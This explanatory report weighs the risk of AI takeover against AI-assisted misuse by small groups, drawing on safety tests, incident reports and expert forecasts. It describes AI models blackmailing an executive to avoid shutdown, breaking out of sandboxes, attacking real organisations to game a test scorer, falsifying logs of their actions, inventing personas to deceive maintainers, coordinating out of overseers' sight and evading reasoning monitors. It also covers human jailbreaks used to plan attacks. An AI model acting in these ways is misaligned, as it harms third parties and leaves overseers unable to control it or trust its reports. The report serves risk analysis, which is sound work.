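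In tests of AI misbehaviour, researchers look for harmful actions that nobody requested. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which a language model managed the email of a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in 79% to 96%.

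The clearest recent example is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which examined whether the model, when asked to complete a cybersecurity test, would attack targets outside it. Other language models simulated everything it did and saw. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install, so its effects can spread far beyond the first victim. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra also invented false identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

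AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the test to listed, local targets. This made some difference, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The model often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

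GPT-6 Astra looked better behaved than its predecessor in other tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives OpenAI's figures for 54,218 simulated tasks, in which the company recorded 34 serious cases of misalignment for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, the model changed a script to get round a safety check. GPT-6 Astra was about half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misbehave in OpenAI's test, but more than four times as likely to complete an attack in AISI's. The two tests used different tasks, and AISI had switched off the filters designed to block hacking. The results suggest that rates measured in one kind of scenario are a poor guide to rates in another.

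Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios to measure how often its models break out of a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The figure fell to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. If these results reflect how the models generally behave, developers can reduce this kind of misbehaviour quickly.

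### Whether the scenarios are too contrived

One objection is that the researchers set the models up to misbehave. Most of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox. The blackmail experiment gave the model a secret, a threat and very few other ways to protect itself, much as a story would. Language models learn from a lot of fiction, so the model may have continued the plot in the most obvious way without having any general tendency to blackmail people. If so, the 96% rate reflects how well the experimenters wrote the scenario more than how dangerous the model is.

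The experiments tested whether a model would do such things under any circumstances, so the high rates are not estimates of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Even if a model was only imitating a character in a story, it would send the executive the same threat if it had access to a real company's email.

Rare circumstances also arise often when enough people use a system. OpenAI found 34 serious cases in 54,218 simulated tasks, or about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, a million tasks a day would produce more than 600 serious cases. Most would be nothing like a takeover, and safeguards should catch some, but a developer could not dismiss them as too rare to matter.

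The objection is weaker still against the test of GPT-6 Astra, because AISI based it on what models had already done outside a simulation. In one incident, AISI found that agents in its own cyber evaluation had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nobody had designed that evaluation to provoke such action. This shows that the behaviour is not simply a product of artificial scenarios, though it does not validate the 29.2% figure.

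### Models that recognise tests

A more serious problem is that models can often tell when researchers are testing them. AISI found in April 2026 that, despite its precautions, an AI agent inside one of its sandboxes could identify the institute by name, infer who one of its human operators was and reconstruct some of the institute's recent research. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

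Suppose a model would break the rules in 10% of real tasks, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises 99% of tests. In 1,000 test runs, it would break the rules about once. Researchers would measure a rate of 0.1%, a hundred times too low, and another 10,000 runs of the same kind would not correct the error. They would need tests the model could not recognise, or a way to examine its internal workings. In the experiment Amodei described, researchers took the second approach by altering a test model's internal state.

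Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models, apart from Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Better recognition of tests may therefore explain some of the improvement in Anthropic's sandbox test, from 39% to 3.1%, but probably not all of it, because Opus 5.5 scored almost as low, at 3.3%, and suspected a test less often.

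Recognising a test might also make a model behave worse. A model that realises it is in a simulation might attack more freely because no real person can be harmed. AISI names this as the main limitation of its study of GPT-6 Astra, though it still considers it "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" elsewhere. The blackmail figures suggest that models behave better when they recognise a test, but those figures come from a different model in a different situation, and what a model writes about its circumstances may not determine its behaviour.

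Developers monitor the reasoning that models write out before they act, but OpenAI found that models like GPT-6 Astra could evade this monitoring, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

Tests of help to attackers partly share this weakness. If a model recognised a test of dangerous knowledge and deliberately did badly, its developer might wrongly place it below a weapons threshold. A study like that of Hong and colleagues is less vulnerable to this, because the models answered ordinary questions from students over eight weeks, and the researchers judged the students' cell cultures and viruses.

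### From test results to the risk of catastrophe

The experiments on help to attackers measure what people could do if they intended an attack. Participants in the laboratory trial were volunteers paid by the hour, so their results do not show how many people would use the same skills to kill. An uplift of 1.4 is also only a multiplier, and trials of this kind cannot measure the starting chance of a catastrophic attack.

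An uplift measured in the laboratory could also raise the number of disasters by a much smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be only twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. That is plausible if many outbreaks would come from accidents or from people who already have the skill.

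The experiments on misbehaviour test for harmful dispositions and do not show that a takeover would succeed. Models mostly broke rules to complete the task they already had. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software during a security test, and Mythos 5 left the sandbox when there was usually no other way to finish. This fits the argument that power is useful to AI systems for almost any goal, but a system that cheats to complete a task may have no tendency to seek lasting control. The results bear mainly on the third premise in Carlsmith's calculation, about how hard it is to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways. They provide almost no evidence for his fifth, that such behaviour would grow until nearly all of humanity had lost power, because the blackmailed executive could not call the police and the networks in Zero Energy had no defenders.

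Developers therefore have to use judgement to turn test results into an overall assessment. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm if it had. One weakness it lists in this argument is that models can recognise tests. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low". A month earlier, it had rated the alignment risk of one model, Claude Opus 5, as "very low". Someone would have to assign a number to either rating before comparing it with an annual hazard from small groups.

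Hacking results are the hardest to assign to one danger or the other, because the same skill would serve both. OpenAI says it has to guard against two routes to severe harm from GPT-6 Astra: malicious people using the model and unauthorised action by the model itself. When a new model breaks into a network that the previous model could not, that is a reason to raise the estimates of both risks, but it gives little indication of which should rise more.

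## Recorded misuse and unauthorised action by AI systems

A criminal and a misaligned AI system can use the same hacking skills, but after a real attack investigators can often find out whether a person intended it. Since 2025, people have used AI for espionage, weapons work and plans to kill, and AI agents have broken into real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. None of these incidents came close to a global catastrophe. They are still the best available evidence of how people and AI systems behave outside simulations, although many incidents probably go unreported.

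### Hacking for states

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it later attributed to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) made the case public two months later. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the hackers tried to get into about 30 organisations around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work by itself, after the hackers deceived it about the purpose.

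The attackers got into some of their targets. Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign* quotes Anthropic's claim that this was the first documented case of an AI agent gaining access to confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies.

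The 80 to 90% figure mainly measures how much labour AI saved. If people do only a tenth to a fifth of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. But hackers who work for a state usually have the skill to attack such targets without AI, so the case does not show that AI gave them any new capability.

A second campaign came to light in December 2026. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) relays a New York Times report, citing US officials, that hackers linked to China had probably broken into several government networks with an AI tool called Artex. The networks included an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, and the FBI's National Crime Information Center. China denied the claims, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to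 breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* adds that the extent of the breaches is unclear. A Chinese engineer had released Artex that summer to help organisations defend themselves, but attackers adapted it. In the week of the report, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that attackers were increasingly using such tools, making intrusions faster and more numerous.

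People held the harmful aim in both campaigns, but a state is not a small group. Artex is more relevant than the first campaign to the risk from small groups, because a company can ban the account of someone who misuses its model, but a tool that people can adapt for themselves is much harder to take back.

### Weapons work and plans to kill

Anthropic published a broader report on misuse in September 2026, and the malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 numbered groups or individuals under it. *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (Elgan, 2026) says that some of them, in Yemen, used Claude to work on hypersonic missiles and a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Elgan takes them to be the Houthis, an armed movement much larger and better supplied than a group like Aum.

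Elgan also mentions attempts to develop biological weapons. There is no publicly known case of someone completing one with help from AI, and the claim in his headline that people are already creating them goes beyond the attempts he mentions.

People have consulted chatbots before more ordinary attacks. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* cites at least five cases, in Singapore, Israel, Florida, Nevada and Finland. In August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager who had allegedly used AI in planning a school attack, according to ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb*. Safeguards do not reliably prevent such use. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) describes a test in which four popular chatbots helped federal investigators posing as ordinary users to plan attacks.

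Companies sometimes learn of a threat before the police do. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* describes at least three conversations with Claude that reached police between August and October 2026, two of which led to arrests. British Columbia is suing OpenAI, alleging that the company identified the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the attack but failed to warn police.

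It is hard to tell how much chatbots contributed to any of these cases. People planned shootings and bombings long before AI existed, and an attacker who consults a chatbot may learn nothing useful. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the people involved wanted to destroy civilisation.

The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died in 2025, alleges in a lawsuit that Google's chatbot Gemini drew him into a delusion and sent him to Miami airport to destroy a truck and any witnesses. No truck appeared. Google says the conversations were part of a long role-play. If the family is right, the chatbot devised a plan for a person to carry out, which reverses the usual roles in misuse. Even that would not show that the chatbot had a lasting aim, because it could have been improvising a violent story.

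### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while taking a test of hacking skill on OpenAI's own computers. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

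OpenAI intended a group of AI agents to work without communicating with each other or accessing the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

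The AI systems were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents also falsified entries in the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, though METR saw only small trials of the method. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that agents wanted to fool the scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

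A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw the others breaking into real servers and called it "clearly unethical". But METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% soon joined, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Most of the activity came from a single internal research model, so this is a real example of many copies sharing a failure, with no well-behaved majority to stop it.

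The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. After losing access on 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring detected them on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

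Agents had been using a similar message board since May, and a team at OpenAI had seen some of this activity late that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down a shared service. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, but the agents had made another by 8 July.

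### Attacks during other tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, beginning in April, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open.

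Three models were responsible. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One of these was at a security company, and Mythos 5 stole and used that company's credentials. It had considered that it might be on the real internet, but wrongly convinced itself that it was not. An unreleased research model broke into one company and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

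Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a fourth case in September.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in late July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, and AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

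In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people who pressed the project's maintainer to accept the code, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but noted that several attempts had failed only because people were vigilant.

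Incidents continued after companies had tightened their controls. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other events. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours. The state also cites incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. No court has yet tested these allegations.

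### Faulty set-ups or early signs of takeover

Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to a failure of set-up and operation than a failure of alignment. People had told Claude to attack a target and had misinformed it about the environment it was in. Claude was therefore similar to the AI system in Shah and colleagues' example, which burns out a power line through ignorance. This explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model carried on after recognising that its target was real.

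The test's set-up also contributed heavily to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had given persistent agents impossible tasks and left out the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. OpenAI also had not applied its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning to the test. The current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

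On this reading, the agents were only doing their task badly. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the break-in, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way that nobody wanted.

One reason to see these incidents as an early sign of takeover is the effort the agents made. OpenAI's agents had to find previously unknown security flaws to get out. Some of them stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials because these might be useful to the group, as instrumental convergence predicts. OpenAI also found that agents probed its systems more and more often during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. At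 AISI, agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for loss of control and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes a September essay by Amodei, who warned that a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He wrote that it might do this with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

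Both readings are partly right. Poor set-ups let many of the agents reach real systems, but they do not explain why the agents attacked those systems when they had reason to think they should not. A real takeover would probably also begin with a badly configured computer, so an incident is not harmless just because a configuration error made it possible. But there is no sign that the agents wanted control for its own sake or beyond the end of the test, and their attacks made sense only as a way to raise their score.

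The incidents therefore support Carlsmith's third premise, that it is hard to build useful systems that do not seek power in unintended ways. They are far from satisfying his fourth, which requires more than $1 trillion of damage. Even the swarm in Amodei's warning would cause less damage than that.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks an independent investigation should determine, among other things, whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation that METR agreed on with OpenAI did not cover this question.

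### What developers see and what criminals hide

Developers keep transcripts of what their agents do in tests, often including the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic had found all three incidents by the day after it began its review. Criminals keep their work secret, and their victims may not notice it. A criminal can also divide the work between several companies' models, or use an open model whose developer sees none of it.

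Suppose developers discover and publish 80% of the attacks by their own AI agents, but only 5% of the attacks by people with AI help become public. If the public record contained 40 of each, the true numbers would be 50 attacks by agents and 800 by people. Nobody knows the real percentages, so a count of known incidents cannot show which type is more common.

Known cases of misuse are also unlikely to be typical. Police may soon contact someone who types a threat into a monitored chatbot, but a patient attacker with scientific training would be more careful. The arrests so far are mostly evidence about careless people, who are probably not the ones most able to cause a catastrophe.

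Developers do not see or publish everything about their own agents. OpenAI's agents used their message board for weeks before the company understood what it was. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents of lost control but told investigators of more than 80, though these were not necessarily all successful attacks. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, most of them presumably minor. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions for METR's investigation, but OpenAI set the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without acknowledgement.

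People can also wrongly blame AI for ordinary failures. When technical faults hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air travel in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. The companies and officials involved attributed the faults to a software bug, a shortage of network capacity and a router installation.

Reporting bias affects small incidents much more than catastrophes, since nobody could overlook the death of a tenth of humanity. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore the most reliable fact in the record, but it is not very informative, because two years without one are compatible with any annual hazard up to about 78%, by the same formula as for the 80 years since the Second World War.

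### How the incidents compare

| Incident | Who wanted the attack | Known harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Hackers sponsored by a state | Access to some of about 30 targets | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| Artex intrusions, 2026 | Hackers linked to China, according to US officials | Breaches of several government systems, extent unclear | Unclear |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents | Loss of credentials and limited private data | Hugging Face cut off access, and OpenAI later stopped the runs |
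| Anthropic's three incidents, from April 2026 | People asked for an attack, but Claude hit the wrong targets | Loss of credentials and exposure of company data, malicious code on 15 systems | Anthropic found them in a later review |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | The agents | None found | AISI stopped the runs within an hour of discovery |

So far, people using AI have probably done more harm than AI agents acting without permission. Spies have used AI to enter government systems, and some people have committed violent attacks after consulting chatbots. No agent acting without permission is known to have injured anyone. This difference is weak evidence about catastrophes, because the spies wanted information and the attackers might have done the same without a chatbot.

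The intentions of today's AI agents also make them look less dangerous than people who already want to kill a great many others. Those people lack only the ability, which AI might provide. An agent that cheats on a test would try to kill people only if it had a different aim, or if killing them helped it achieve the one it had. However, training could change agents' aims within months, while the number of murderous people in the world changes slowly.

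The agents were more persistent than their limited aim would suggest. They rebuilt their message board after losing it, and new agents took over projects others had started, so the work did not depend on any one agent. Still, a large share of the runs ended on 12 July, and activity on the message board then fell sharply. State hackers and committed terrorists, by contrast, would not stop because a test had ended.

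The agents were easy to stop once somebody noticed them, because they ran on computers that belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI. Noticing them was harder, and AISI's agents had been active for up to three days before it discovered what they were doing. It then took an hour to contain them. If an agent copied itself elsewhere, defenders would lose the main advantage they had in all these incidents, which was control of the computers the agents ran on.

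Human misuse is harder to end, since a banned user can switch to another company or an open model. Theft could make this worse, because a developer can't monitor a stolen copy of its model or switch it off. The Straits Times mentions a Financial Times report that state-backed hackers could still successfully attack Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic replied that the RAND Corporation had made the assessments without access to its systems.

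The break-in at Hugging Face also matters for the risk from small groups, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. AI Impacts argued that people who want to cause destruction have needed human helpers, who might refuse or go to the police. The behaviour of the 700 agents suggests that AI systems could replace such helpers in a cyberattack, since the few that refused did not stop the rest. But those agents were trying to pass a test, and their willingness to break into a company's servers does not show that they would knowingly help to kill people.

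## Expert surveys, forecasts and published estimates

Past attacks and recent incidents are not enough to estimate the probability of catastrophe, so researchers have asked specialists and experienced forecasters for estimates. Only a few sources give figures for both risks over the same period, and these rarely include a figure for small groups specifically. The usual substitute is the risk of a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, which leaves out other weapons.

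### Estimates from 2008 to 2023

In Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey, the median estimates of the chance of human extinction before 2100 were 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, and 2% from an engineered pandemic. The last two could be grouped as human misuse, because people would be using both. Adding their medians, which is a rough method, gives about 7% and ranks human misuse above AI. Nuclear terrorism was the item closest to the small-group danger, with a median of 15% for at least a million deaths and 0.03% for extinction.

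In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 for AI with aims that conflict with humanity's, and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that such numbers are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". His two figures differ by a factor of three, which is less than the factor of ten in an order of magnitude, so the gap is smaller than the precision he claimed. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord wrote that Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions and poor preparation but had also led to better vaccines, and that the public had become much more aware of the dangers of AI. These developments don't clearly change his ranking of AI above engineered pandemics.

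The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) produced much more detailed figures between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had done very well at short-term forecasting, and 80 experts. Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. For engineered pathogens, Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives medians of 0.01% for superforecasters and 1% for biorisk experts.

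In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published estimates for the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. According to *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, he gave an 11% chance that most humans die because of an AI takeover, and a 9% chance that most die for other reasons resulting from AI or the rapid change it brings, such as more destructive war or terrorism. The 9% figure includes wars between states, so the part due to small groups must be smaller. He put the total chance of takeover at 22%, which implies that most people would survive many of the takeovers he imagined. Christiano described all these numbers as rough guesses that changed from day to day.

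### What newer studies ask

More recent studies tend to use narrower questions about one danger. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

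The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. They put the annual risk in that world at 1.25%, or 0.4% with strong safeguards, which would remove about 90% of the increase. Under these safeguards, companies would keep their leading models closed and protect them against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals), and the law would require makers of genetic material to screen customers and orders. The first part looks difficult now that open models trail the best closed ones by only months.

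If these annual risks stayed constant for 75 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 20% at 0.3% a year and 68% at 1.5% a year. But 100,000 deaths is about 0.001% of humanity. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, which would require a disaster about 8,000 times as deadly.

By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists on the test, which met the condition attached to the 1.5% figure. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. A later group of forecasters still gave a median estimate well below 1.5% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people about the laboratory trial with novices, and their median probability for a similar outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, with the middle half of these first answers running from 0.005% to 1%. Among the 65 who answered again after learning that AI had helped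 the novices little, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The later group may have concluded that a high test score is weaker evidence of an attacker's chances than the earlier group had assumed.

In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study published in June 2026, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 categories of AI risk over a five-year horizon, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities if companies stay on their current course, and 21% from cyberattacks, weapons and other mass harm. These figures do not separate takeover from misuse, because the first category includes weapons development and hacking as well as misalignment. The threshold for catastrophe is also low. Either more than a million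 deaths or losses of more than $100 billion would count, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates of the chance that a catastrophe from any source would kill more than 10% of humanity, and the chance that AI would directly cause one. The difference between the two estimates includes the risk from nuclear war and natural pandemics, so it does not measure the risk from small groups alone. It is also unclear whether a pandemic counts as "directly" caused by AI if a person made the pathogen with AI help.

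AI Impacts has asked AI researchers how concerned people should be about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, which is close to the small-group danger. Their answers can't be compared with estimates of the probability of takeover, because concern depends on how bad a disaster would be as well as how likely it is. Someone might be very concerned about an unlikely disaster because it would be terrible, or about a likely one that would kill far fewer people.

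### The ratio between the two estimates

The table shows each source's AI figure divided by its figure for the other danger. A ratio above 1 means the source rates AI as the larger danger.

| Source and date | Horizon | Threshold | AI | Other danger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | 10% | 30%, engineered pandemic | 0.33 |
| Same | Before 2100 | At least 1 billion dead | 5% | 10%, engineered pandemic | 0.5 |
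| Same | Before 2100 | Extinction | 5% | 2%, engineered pandemic | 2.5 |
| Ord, 2020 | A century | Existential catastrophe | 10% | 3.3%, engineered pandemics | 3 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | By 2100 | Over 10% dead within five years | 2.13% | 0.8%, engineered pathogens | 2.7 |
| Same | By 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% | 0.01%, engineered pathogens | 38 |
| XPT experts in each field, 2022 | By 2100 | Over 10% dead within five years | 12% | 3%, engineered pathogens | 4 |
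| Same | By 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% | 1%, engineered pathogens | 3 |
| Christiano, 2023 | Ten years after powerful AI | Most humans dead | 11% | 9%, all causes except takeover | 1.2 |
| MIT study, 2026 | Five years | Over 1 million dead, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 21.5% | 21%, weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 1.0 |

The ratio between the AI and pandemic estimates may be more informative than the estimates themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people in the tournament who gave a high estimate for one risk tended to give high estimates for others. If a pessimist's figures are all three times too high, the ratio between them is still correct. In the rows for extinction or existential catastrophe, the AI estimates differ by a factor of 26 and the pandemic estimates by a factor of 330,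 yet three of the four ratios lie between 2.5 and 3.

That agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be. Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom were colleagues at Oxford, and the tournament recruited many of its experts from among people who study existential risk, who had probably seen Ord's figures. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* warns that people could anchor too strongly on his numbers.

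Estimates of the ratio between two risks do not always agree better than estimates of the risks themselves. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' extinction figure for AI is about five times their figure for nuclear war. Hadshar nonetheless writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree about how AI, nuclear war and natural disasters compare.

In two of the three sources that used more than one threshold, AI looks relatively worse for extinction than for lesser catastrophes. The tournament figures show why. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast is crude, but it suggests that superforecasters thought an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to cause extinction about once in 80 cases, compared with about once in six for an AI catastrophe of that size. The experts' figures imply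 one in three for pandemics and one in four for AI. The two groups therefore roughly agreed on how likely an AI catastrophe was to lead to extinction, but disagreed widely about a pandemic. The superforecasters' lower estimate for pandemics fits better with the difficulty a pathogen would have in reaching isolated people.

Their ratio of 38 is still fragile because it depends on a pandemic estimate of one in 10,000, which people find hard to distinguish from one in 1,000. Williams reports that the superforecasters' figure for extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold between the surveys before and after the tournament. If they had kept their earlier figure, the ratio would have been about 4. Restricting the AI estimate to people who also completed the final survey lowers it from 0.38% to about 0.23%, and the ratio to about 22.

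Estimates for individual risks may also leave some risks out. The superforecasters' separate medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and non-biological natural disasters add up to less than 0.5%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Some of the gap comes from adding medians, and some may reflect technologies the forecasters weren't asked about. The gap is about 50 times as large as their estimate for engineered pathogens, so if even a small part of it belonged to weapons in the hands of small groups, the ratio of AI risk to small-group risk would be much lower.

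### States, accidents and double counting

The pandemic figures are also a poor measure of the risk from small groups, because they include pandemics caused by states. On a separate tournament question about biological weapons that kill more than 100,000 people, the superforecasters expected 0.038 such events by 2050 from non-state actors and 0.15 from states, according to Williams. Non-state actors therefore accounted for about a fifth of the total. If they accounted for the same share of engineered pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' ratio for that threshold would rise from 2.7 to about 13.

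However, accidents caused by a few people also count as small-group catastrophes, and forecasters think they add substantially to the risk. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the probability of various precursors of existential risk, including biological weapons (2.2%) and unintentional biological or chemical disasters (2.6%). Its three forecasters disagreed much more about accidents than about weapons, with estimates for accidents ranging from 0.8% to 10%. If half of the tournament's engineered pandemics were accidents and non-state actors caused a fifth of the rest, small groups would be responsible for 60% of them, and the ratio would be about 4.4.

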